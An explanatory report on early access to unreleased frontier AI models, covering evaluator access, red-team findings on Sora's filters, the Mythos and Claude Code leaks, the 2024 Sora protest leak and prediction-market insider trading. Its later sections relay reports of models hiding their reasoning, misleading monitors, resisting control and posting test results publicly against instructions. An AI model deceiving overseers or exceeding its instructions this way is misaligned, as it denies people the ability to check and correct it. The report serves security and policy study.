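# Leaks and Misuse of Early Access to Unreleased Frontier AI Models

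## Who uses a model before its release, and on what terms

Developers of advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, let some people outside the company use a new model before the public can. This is called early access. It is given to contractors who rate the model's answers, safety testers, government scientists, business customers and, for video models, artists. A model is unreleased until the general public can use it, even if the developer has already announced it. Early access helps a developer find faults in time to fix them, but it also means that more people could talk about the model, pass their access to someone else, or use the model in ways the developer forbids.

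Most of these outsiders never receive the model itself, which is a very large file of numbers (its weights) that normally stays on the developer's computers. Some use the model through a web page, much as ChatGPT users do. Others use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and collect the answers, thousands at a time if a test requires it. The developer's service identifies permitted users by a credential, which may be a login, a key or a token. A key is a string of characters, so a copy usually works as well as the original.

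Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, check accounts and monitor use. They also run classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs and block prohibited ones. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), output classifiers for Sora, the company's video generator, check two frames of every second of video, and the user never receives a video they flag as unsafe. (A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's risks and its own work to reduce them.) An unreleased model may have weaker safeguards than the eventual product, or none, and some testers need a model in that state.

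### One model's way to the public

GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fortune (2026) described on 1 September as OpenAI's current frontier model, is a convenient example of pre-release use, though some stages require examples from other models.

During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. While training continues, contractors write sample answers or mark the better of two outputs, and the developer trains later checkpoints on their work. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's statement that "human trainers" supplied some of the training data for two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, and notes that OpenAI leaves the exact methods unclear. Raters need little more than a web page that shows prompts and outputs. Many work for an outside firm and reach the model through a vendor environment, a computer system that the firm runs or has someone run for it.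 Little is public about how long these raters keep their access or what their contracts require.

OpenAI's own staff also use the model before its release. For the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that an alignment evaluation, a test for behaviour the model's developers did not intend, can block internal use. OpenAI also wrote that it encrypts the checkpoints.

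External evaluators, outside bodies that test for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, usually get access when the model is close to finished. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, was one of the evaluators for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes access to several checkpoints and gives results for the one SecureBio understood to represent the launch version. On the BioTIER test, that checkpoint refused 66% of high-risk prompts and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. The best performers on the test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts, with help from safeguards outside the model. An evaluator can therefore know before launch how often a model will answer dangerous questions, which is quite sensitive information.

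OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the agreements that its evaluators sign. The outputs of a "Non-Public Model", the evaluator's findings from it, and the terms of the agreement are all confidential. Evaluators must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Any version or snapshot that the public cannot use on the proposed publication date counts as non-public, so the restriction can outlast the launch if the evaluator worked on a checkpoint that OpenAI never released. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offers all its evaluators payment, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline it. The payment never depends on the result.

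OpenAI says it invites outside testers because their tests catch blind spots, support its safety claims and build trust. Another reason, given in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is that the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a company that wants to ship it, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Outside testers have no launch date to meet, but those who depend on the developer for access and payment are still under some pressure.

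Government institutes do similar work with more knowledge of weapons and state hacking, and they tend to get deeper access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It received prototypes of the safeguards and "helpful-only" versions of the models, which developers train to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI also switched off some protections for the testers, including the system that bans accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had similar access to models ranging from completely unprotected to fully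 safeguarded.

Early access rests on voluntary agreements, so an institute that gets one model early has no guarantee of getting the next. In October 2026 The Indian Express reported that AISI was testing Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. The same article cited a letter in which AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Creative testers receive something closer to a product. More than 300 artists and other users had access to Sora for nine months before its release, and in return OpenAI learned what professionals wanted from it. Their complaints about the visible watermark led the company to let paying users download videos without one.

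Members of the public sometimes use an unreleased model without knowing which one it is. Visitors to comparison sites such as LMArena see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Developers occasionally enter an unreleased model on these sites under a code name, which gets them many votes from ordinary users. Visitors use the model through a text box and sign no confidentiality agreement with the developer.

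Selected customers, or trusted partners, are often the last group to get access before a model's general release. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, it opened a limited preview to a small group of partners at the US government's request and told the government who was taking part. It planned a general release within weeks. Partners want a head start with the model, and the developer gets feedback from real work and, eventually, sales.

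### When the last stage does not end

After early access, developers sometimes do not release a model to the general public, or release only some of its capabilities. In a restricted release, the developer announces a model but offers it only to chosen organisations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, through its programme Project Glasswing.

OpenAI gave broad access to Astra but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity uses. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to organisations in an OpenAI programme, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of "alpha testers", with a wider programme for defenders afterwards (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It had concluded that the model could find unknown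 security flaws in well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It wanted defenders to have that ability before attackers did. OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Fortune reported that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

This report counts a restricted release as early access because the security problem is the same whether a general release comes in three weeks or never. Only those on a list can use the model, and anyone who gets around the list reaches something the developer chose to withhold from the public. If anything, a restricted release is more serious, since the developer usually restricts a model because of what it can do. By this definition, the full version of Astra stayed unreleased after the guarded version went on sale.

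### How much access evaluators actually get

AISI's arrangement with OpenAI was unusually generous. Two papers from January 2026 cover the ordinary case, and both classify access by how much of the model's inner workings the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the tester full access, including to the model's internal calculations as it runs.

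Brundage and colleagues found that outside testers mostly work through a black-box API and that their access "only rarely" starts more than a few weeks before launch. The developer decides who gets access, and the contracts are bespoke and confidential. Mundane practical problems can ruin a test: very low request limits, mid-test model updates that invalidate earlier results, and weaker versions that the provider swaps in without notice when its servers are overloaded. Some of this rests on the authors' own experience, because little of it is published. Several of them work for evaluators and would benefit from wider access, so the paper is partly advocacy, but they are also among the few people in a position to know how this access works.

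*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. Longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluator has in effect tested a different one.

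Charnock and colleagues count access to helpful-only models, and the option to disable the classifiers, as "black-box" access. A tester with such access can't see the model's internals but can get an answer to nearly any question the model is able to answer, so black-box access can be less safe than it sounds. The depth of access matters most for theft of the model, but which safeguards are on matters more for misuse.

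Some testers get longer access, mostly in programmes that developers run themselves. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from 29 countries snapshots of the model over several months, according to the company's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A hundred people with access for months are harder to track than one laboratory with access for a week, so the figure of a few weeks understates how exposed some models have been.

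### What early testing has changed

Sora is the clearest documented case of outside testing leading to changes in a model's safeguards before launch. From September to December 2024, red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations on successive versions of the product and its protections. They found that medical, science-fiction or fantasy settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content. They also found that a user could upload a harmless image or video and use the editing tools to turn it, step by step, into something that a single text prompt would not have produced. OpenAI added protections against the use of those settings to get sexual content, closed gaps in the input and output filters before release, and adjusted the thresholds of its classifiers.

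It is harder to tell how much safer that made Sora. OpenAI reports that the finished system stopped 97.59% of about 200 violating samples of nudity and suggestive content, but gives no earlier figure for comparison. The account also comes from the developer. But the faults were specific and were fixed before the public could exploit them, which is the main purpose of early testing.

AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of OpenAI's fixes concerned settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. By the end, AISI judged that developing an attack that worked on any harmful request and evaded the full moderation system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI does not date each fix, so it is unclear how many came before the two launches.

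Some of the successes that developers cite came from testing released products. OpenAI reports, for example, that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had used early access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the released product. This is a good argument for outside testing but a weaker one for testing before release.

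### Leaks and misuse are different failures

People use the word "leak" for events that have little in common. In a disclosure leak, facts about an unreleased model, such as its name, launch date, a test score or a screenshot, become known without the developer's consent, but nobody new can use the model. The developer cannot take the information back, but the damage is often commercial. The leak becomes a security matter when the facts concern a weakness in the safeguards.

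In an access leak, uninvited people gain access to the model. Some Sora testers caused one deliberately in November 2024 by opening their access to the public in protest. The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was another. As long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can end an access leak by cancelling the credential. The harm then depends on how long the developer took to cancel it, what people did in the meantime and which safeguards were running.

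Misuse by an invited user involves no leak, because the right person is using a valid credential. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. They treat this as an extreme case and expect that technical, legal and physical protections can contain most of the security risk of wider access, though this is a judgment about what is likely, not a count of incidents.

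What a stranger can get with a lost key therefore depends on whose key it was. A business customer's key may give them a product with safeguards a few weeks early, while the key of an evaluator with a helpful-only version gives them a model that does not refuse.

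## How facts about unreleased models get out

A disclosure leak can start with a file the developer left publicly accessible, a name in a product's code, or a person who talks. The best-documented disclosure leaks in 2026 came from the developers' own mistakes and from their employees. Outsiders given early access appear to have played a small part.

### Files that Anthropic left open

In March 2026, anyone with some technical skill could read Anthropic's draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model the public had not heard of. Nolan (2026) explained how this happened in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. Anthropic publishes its blog through a content management system, software that stores a website's text and images. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting, and staff had apparently forgotten to change it for some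 files. Without logging in, a person could get a list of the stored files and download ones that had never appeared on the website.

Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the store at Fortune's request and found close to 3,000 unpublished files. Most seemed to be leftover images, banners and logos. One had a title about an employee's parental leave. Another described a private retreat in the English countryside where the heads of large European companies would experience unreleased Claude capabilities. Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on 26 March, and the company closed off the store the same day, blaming "human error in the CMS configuration". It is unclear how long the drafts had been publicly accessible or how many other people had found them.

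According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the two drafts differed only in the model's name, which was Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. The Capybara version used the new name in its title and text but still had "Claude Mythos" in its subtitle. In both, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, that the model belonged to a new tier above Opus (until then the company's largest), and that it scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity.

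The passage on cybersecurity got the most attention. Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and expected a wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It therefore planned to give access first to a small group of organisations, so they could strengthen their own code before attackers had anything similar, and then to widen access gradually through the API. The model was also very expensive to run, and Anthropic wanted to make it more efficient before any general release.

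Anthropic confirmed only part of this. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who described a general-purpose model that was clearly better than its predecessors at reasoning, coding and security work. The spokesperson called it "a step change" and the most capable model Anthropic had built, and confirmed that a small group of early access customers was testing it. The quoted statement did not include the claim that the model was far ahead of every competitor in cyber capabilities. A draft announcement is weak evidence for such a claim, since a company writes it to launch a product and may tone it down before publishing.

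No customer or tester with early access leaked these documents, but their exposure revealed that the model had an early access programme.

Five days later Anthropic caused another leak that, like the first, didn't come through early access. It uploaded a new release of Claude Code, its coding tool, to npm, a platform where developers share software. The upload should have contained only the finished program, but it also included the tool's source code, around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that an early version of the tool had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX who had also reviewed the Mythos drafts, found more signs of Capybara in the code and thought Anthropic might release a "fast" and a "slow" version. Anthropic again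 blamed human error and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked.

Mistakes like these are common in the technology industry. In 2018, for instance, Apple revealed the names of new iPhones in a public file on its website a few hours before the launch. Developers have more reason to worry about Nolan's point that AI coding tools can search large numbers of public files for patterns, so finding what a company has left public now takes less skill.

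### What the Mythos leak did to share prices

Shares in American cybersecurity companies fell the day after Fortune published its report. By 15:15 GMT on 27 March, CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, Zscaler 5.6%, Netskope 6.3% and Tenable 8.3% (ShareCompare, 2026). The iShares Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares across the sector, fell 4.5% (Inshorts, *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%*). Bloomberg attributed the drop to the Fortune report, according to PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks*.

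Investors seem to have feared that a model this good at security work would take business from security companies. Analysts were calmer. The bank Berenberg noted that Claude could already find and fix some flaws in code, so the reported abilities were not new in principle. Stephens, an investment firm, argued that models like Mythos might increase cyber threats and so barely reduce the need for security products (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*).

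It is hard to say how much of the fall the leak itself caused. Some of the same shares dropped again after Anthropic's official announcement in April. Zscaler lost 11.4% in a day and CrowdStrike 7.5%, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. The sector had also fallen in February, when Anthropic added a security tool to Claude. Investors were reacting to what Anthropic's models could do, and the leak mostly changed when they heard about it. Anyone who had come across the drafts before 26 March could still have made money the next day by betting against these companies, but no such trade has come to light.

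### Names in code and catalogues

Engineers often have to add a new model's name to a product's code before launch to test the two together. If that code reaches users early, hobbyists who search it will find the name. In May 2026, Mint relayed a report by Testing Catalog, a site that tracks unreleased features, that references to "claude-mythos-1-preview" had appeared in Anthropic's source code and in the interface of Claude Security, its tool for finding software flaws. Some users had also seen "Mythos 1" in Claude itself. Mint reported only that they saw the name, not that they ran the model, which would have been an access leak.

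Traces also appeared on the cloud services of Google and Amazon, which sell access to other companies' models. Testing Catalog linked these traces to Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities, in which selected organisations were already using Mythos. This is the only case here that came partly through early access, because a partner that supplies a model to invited users needs some entry for it in its own systems. The references in Anthropic's own products did not involve outsiders.

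Mint took the traces as a hint that a wider release was near. The traces added little to Anthropic's earlier public statements that it would release models of this class generally once it had strong enough safeguards, and that no company had such safeguards yet. Names in code are also unreliable because developers change them, as the two drafts in March show. Reports in October 2026 of a listing for a model called Fable 5.5 are unconfirmed.

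### People who talk

Outside testers are an obvious source of leaks because they know what a model can do and may know roughly when it will launch. A confidentiality agreement can't stop them from talking to a journalist anonymously, but a tester caught doing so would probably not get early access to the next model. Leaks by testers are hard to count, because when a news report cites unnamed sources, readers cannot tell whether they were employees, contractors or testers.

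The content of a leak sometimes hints at its source. In March 2026 The Decoder relayed reports that OpenAI had finished pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) a model code-named "Spud". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said internally that it could "really accelerate the economy". An internal remark suggests that the source was an employee, but doesn't prove it.

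The largest such leak came on 24 November 2026, when Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, described unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that were more powerful than any available to the public. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said that the models had been difficult, and at times impossible, to control in some tests. Some insiders wanted both companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

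The sources also disclosed what the models could do and what the companies might do with them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relayed that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Both companies were considering whether to keep their strongest models for internal use, offer limited versions to selected users, or stop training them further. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026), in *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά*, stressed that neither company had made a formal decision.

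The account draws on two dozen sources, which is a lot, and the companies did not deny it in their replies. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. Some of the underlying events were already public. Ta Nea pointed to a July report in which OpenAI described an internal model that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment, then posted its results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although its instructions were to share them on Slack. Anthropic had published similar incidents in October. But the sources were anonymous, and nobody outside the companies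 can check the most alarming claim, that control was sometimes impossible, without knowing what the tests were.

The sources were familiar with discussions inside the two companies, and many were employees, so this leak does not appear to have come through an early access programme. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price for the first time in early trading that day. IBTimes UK reported the fall without linking it to the Axios article, and the two may be unrelated.

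### What rivals and attackers learn

A rival who read the Mythos drafts learned that Anthropic had finished training a model it considered far better than its last one, and that a general release was some way off. That information helps a rival decide whether to hurry its own launch and which abilities to work on. The drafts did not explain how to build such a model, at least as Fortune and The Decoder reported them, and Anthropic was preparing to announce most of the contents anyway. The rival gained a few weeks' notice, which can matter in a year when, as The Decoder noted, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public and had reason to time the release of their best models accordingly.

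Nolan judged the source code leak potentially more damaging to Anthropic than the leak of the drafts, and that seems right, because the company could not make the code secret again by releasing a product. Much of what Claude Code can do comes from its harness, the software around the model that directs its use of other tools and limits what it may do. Competitors could study the harness for as long as they liked and use what they learned to improve their own products.

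Attackers could learn from the drafts to expect a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but the drafts gave them no way to use it, and defenders could read the same warning. The people who used Mythos without permission in April got access through a partner. An attacker would get more from narrower facts, such as which requests get past a filter or how the developer's internal systems fit together. Paz thought that the details of Anthropic's internal APIs and processes in the Claude Code leak could help skilled attackers understand how the company runs its models and look for ways around the safeguards. An evaluator's unpublished findings about the safeguards would be even more dangerous.

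### Betting on a launch date

People can also trade on facts about a release in prediction markets such as Polymarket, where they buy and sell contracts on future events. A contract might pay $1 if a company releases a model by a certain date and nothing if it doesn't, so the price roughly reflects how likely traders think the release is. If the price is 10 cents, someone who knows the launch is tomorrow can make 90 cents on each contract.

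OpenAI has dismissed at least one employee over activity on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told staff that the person had used confidential company information in connection with these markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so it is not known whether they concerned a model's release.

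Bets on prediction markets also provide circumstantial evidence of leaks. Unusual Whales, a financial data service, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as likely based on knowledge from inside OpenAI, Gizmodo reported. They included bets on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its ChatGPT browser in 2025, 13 new accounts opened and bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made a total of over $13,000, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

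The browser bets are the most suspicious of these because so many new accounts made the same bet so late. The December winnings are much weaker evidence of inside knowledge, since some of the many people who bet on release dates will be right, and a careful outsider could have guessed the date from traces in code. None of this evidence points specifically to a tester or partner, though people with early access may know a launch date as well as employees do.

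No court has yet convicted anyone of trading on the release of an AI model. The closest criminal case involves Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in May 2026 that he used confidential company information to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The information was Google's "Year in Search" data, which ranks the year's most popular searches, and did not concern a model. Spagnuolo asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

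Whether the law covers launch dates depends on two questions that the courts have not settled. One is whether a launch date is property, which matters for a wire fraud charge. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) explains that an appeals court overturned an earlier conviction in 2025 because confidential business information counts as property only if it has economic value of its own to the company and taking it causes commercial harm. A developer could argue that the date of a major launch meets both conditions, but proving this might require it to discuss its commercial plans in court.

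The other question is whether a bet on a launch counts as a "swap", a financial contract regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). If it does, prosecutors can charge commodities fraud without proving that the information was property. In October 2026, a federal court in New York left this question for trial in the case of a soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* counted four CFTC cases by then, none about a model release.

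Under the CFTC's approach, the trader must also have broken a duty to the source of the information. A tester who signed a confidentiality agreement and then bet on the launch would have done so, but someone who found the date in an unsecured file probably would not, because they had promised nothing to anyone. The law may therefore apply more easily to people with early access than to strangers who profit from a developer's carelessness.

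Some people defend informed betting, arguing that it moves the price towards the truth and everyone else can then read it. Prediction market operators at first suggested that they would welcome it, and Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has spoken well of the incentives it creates. But a large enough bet is itself a disclosure leak, since rivals can infer from a sudden jump in the price that a launch is close. The public benefit seems very small for a launch date, and the trader's profit comes from the people on the other side of the bet.

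### When a leak serves the public

The case for disclosure is much stronger when the facts concern danger. Before 26 March, the public did not know that Anthropic was letting selected customers test a model it thought posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Other organisations had an interest in knowing, because attackers might soon have a similar model. But Anthropic was about to publish its own warning, so the leak mainly made the news public sooner.

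The Axios sources told the public that some of the companies' own staff doubted they could control the models they were building, which the companies might never have disclosed themselves. If keeping a model internal does not make it safe, as Anthropic itself said, then outsiders have a stake in models they will never use. Companies also choose which incidents to publish, and some of the employees feared that their executives would put profit before safety. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Unlike anonymous quotes in the press, testimony to Congress would let lawmakers question the witnesses, ask the companies for the test results, and hear in private any details that would help an attacker.

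## The Sora leak: testers who opened their access in protest

Two years before insiders told Axios about unreleased models, a group of artists let the public use one. On the morning of 26 November 2024, the group, which called itself PR Puppets, put up a page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and programs. Anyone could use the page to make videos with Sora. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked*, visitors typed a short description and got a clip of up to 10 seconds at 1080p (full high definition). The queue was long, and by 12:01 p.m. Eastern time, after about three hours, the page had stopped working.

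### How strangers used Sora without having it

When a visitor typed a description on the page, the group's program sent it to Sora's API with a token that OpenAI had given to its testers. OpenAI's computers generated the video and sent it back to the page. Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the program, found that it called the API directly with fixed login data from Hugging Face (The Decoder, *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work*, 2024).

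The model never left OpenAI. The files in PR-Puppets' *PR-Puppet-Sora* were a 16-kilobyte script and two smaller ones, whereas the weights of a large video model take up many gigabytes. The code only passed requests to Sora, although Artnet wrote that the artists had leaked Sora's code. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that a leak of Sora's code and weights would have been much worse. People could then have run the model on their own machines without its filters, and OpenAI could not have stopped them.

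Visitors may not have received the access keys themselves. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* described the artists as sharing their keys. But a user quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Sora was leaked in protest over allegations of ‘art washing’* (2024) suggested copying the page, and said his own attempt had failed. Hugging Face lets people store keys separately from a program's public files. If the group did this, a copied page would have lacked the keys, and visitors would have had nothing they could use once the original page stopped working.

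Every new video needed a valid token, so OpenAI could end the leak by rejecting all tokens. The company confirmed to Goldman that it had "temporarily paused user access", and the group added a note to its letter saying that the pause applied to all the artists. OpenAI did not explain why it suspended everyone when it could presumably have cancelled only the tokens in use. The group included several testers and had not named its members at first, so someone could have replaced a cancelled token with another. Suspending everyone prevented that, but it also took the tool away from hundreds of artists who had done nothing wrong.

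It is not clear how long the artists went without access. OpenAI said its red teamers kept their access into December, so either the suspension was short or it did not apply to them.

### About twenty testers out of three hundred

More than 300 people in over 60 countries used Sora during the artist programme. The Washington Post put the number of leakers at around 20, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*, while Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to ‘AI Overlords’ and Leak OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator* credited the accompanying letter to 16 people. The group added names during the day, which may explain the difference. The later version in *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, by Elwes, Akten and colleagues, lists 17 names, some of them duos or collectives, followed by "other anonymous Sora testers".

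Writing the letter was separate from lending a token, which needed only one person. Data Phoenix said only that the group included at least two members of the programme. In *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, Elwes (2024) credits an anonymous "hacktivist" as joint organiser of the letter and thanks several other people for helping to edit it. It is unclear whether all of them were testers. Nobody has published a count of the testers who knew about the plan or agreed with it.

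Many more people signed the letter afterwards. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) put the number at more than 600 artists by the next day. That is about twice the size of the whole programme, so most of the signers can't have been testers. The figure is a little doubtful, because the article may have mistaken "likes" for signatures. It described the letter as signed on Hugging Face, where the group's page had 640 likes about a month later, but signatures were collected on a separate website. Signing showed support for the artists' complaint, and signers need not have used Sora or approved of the leak.

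### What the artists wanted

The artists said OpenAI had invited them as early testers, red teamers and creative partners, then used them for "art washing", meaning it used their reputations to make a product look useful to artists. They said hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback unpaid for a company worth $150 billion, and the only reward was a competition in which a few artists would have their films screened. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every clip before an artist could share it, which left little room for criticism. They asked for fair pay and more openness, and recommended open-source video generators, which anyone can download and run. They did not oppose AI as a tool for art.

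OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool. It said it had given the artists free access and would keep supporting them with grants and events. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the artists' only obligations were to use Sora "responsibly" and not to share confidential details while it was in development. OpenAI did not say what responsible use meant or which details were confidential.

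That reply does not really answer the complaint about unpaid work, because people can do useful work voluntarily. The artists made more than 500,000 requests over nine months, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had used what it learned from them to improve the model's behaviour and its compliance with the safety rules. It also took some of the prompts for its safety evaluations from their requests. This does not settle whether OpenAI should have paid the artists, who were also getting an expensive tool for free.

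An artist from the programme who did not join the protest thought the exchange was fair. The artist's article, *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (Domus, 2024), describes months of free use and a head start over other professionals, with no duty to report bugs or promote the company. The competition prizes were low, at around $1,500, but entering was optional, and the artist valued the travel and exposure that came with it. The protesters had the same benefits for months and gave them up only a few weeks before the launch. Another tester, the musician André Allen Anjos, said most artists in the programme did not share the protesters' view.

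These two accounts are of some use as evidence because both testers had used the same programme, but they don't show what the other 280 or so testers thought. Anjos also told reporters that a non-disclosure agreement limited what he could say, according to Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024). If testers who were happy with the programme felt unable to speak freely, unhappy ones probably did too.

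The accounts conflict mainly over the approval rule. The protesters said OpenAI checked every clip before publication. The artist in Domus recalled being free to publish anything that respected intellectual property rights. In its published replies, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the rule. OpenAI may have treated unapproved clips as confidential, or different artists may have had different terms. The contracts would settle the question, but they are not public.

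For at least one organiser, the protest was about more than pay and approval. Two weeks after the leak, Elwes objected to the training of AI models on artists' work without permission, asking why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if theirs was not off limits to OpenAI. The letter had mentioned training data only in passing, but Sora's was already in question because OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had said in March 2024 that she wasn't sure whether it included YouTube videos.

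### What came of three hours of open access

Visitors made 217 videos before the page stopped working, according to Elwes, or about one for every 2,300 requests the artists had made in the programme. Slashpage's *Leaked Sora Gallery* (2024), a user-made collection, has 87 of them. None of the press reports describes a harmful video, and no injury, fraud or deception has been traced to the leak. Serious harm would probably have been reported, since there were so few videos and excited users shared many of them openly, but there is no public list of all 217.

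The danger from Sora was fake video, such as sexual images of real people, impersonation and false news. The model could not have done the kind of damage people fear from the strongest language models. OpenAI found no evidence that it posed a significant risk in cybersecurity or weapons development, or through acting on its own.

The safeguards on the leaked version are not known for certain. OpenAI was still changing them as its red teamers found faults, and its published description covers the version it launched in December. At least some filters seem to have been on. Most of the clips users posted carried OpenAI's visible watermark, and Elwes complained that the programme was full of safety, legal and creative restrictions. As far as the reports show, the page accepted only typed descriptions, so users could not edit uploads, a method that had worked for the red teamers.

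The leak did defeat the safeguards that depend on knowing the user. OpenAI could see a tester's token on each request, but not who had typed the prompt. It could not check that visitors were adults, which it required of users at launch, or ban a visitor who kept trying to make prohibited videos. It could only cut off the tester, which would also cut off everyone else using the page.

The group's code pointed to a "turbo" version of Sora, with preset visual styles and some options for customising the result. The version OpenAI first showed in February 2024 reportedly took more than ten minutes to make a one-minute clip, so a faster one suggested that a launch was close. OpenAI released Sora on 9 December, 13 days after the leak, with clips of up to 20 seconds. Cizek and anlen, who write about AI and documentary film, later credited images to "Sora Turbo".

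The public also got its first look at videos that OpenAI had not selected. Since February, people had seen only demonstrations chosen by the company or films by artists who had time to discard failures. One filmmaker had needed hundreds of attempts with an early version to get a usable clip. The leaked videos impressed many users, though the gallery's author noticed that Sora did not always follow the description. The videos helped anyone deciding whether to pay for Sora, but those people could have tried it themselves less than two weeks later.

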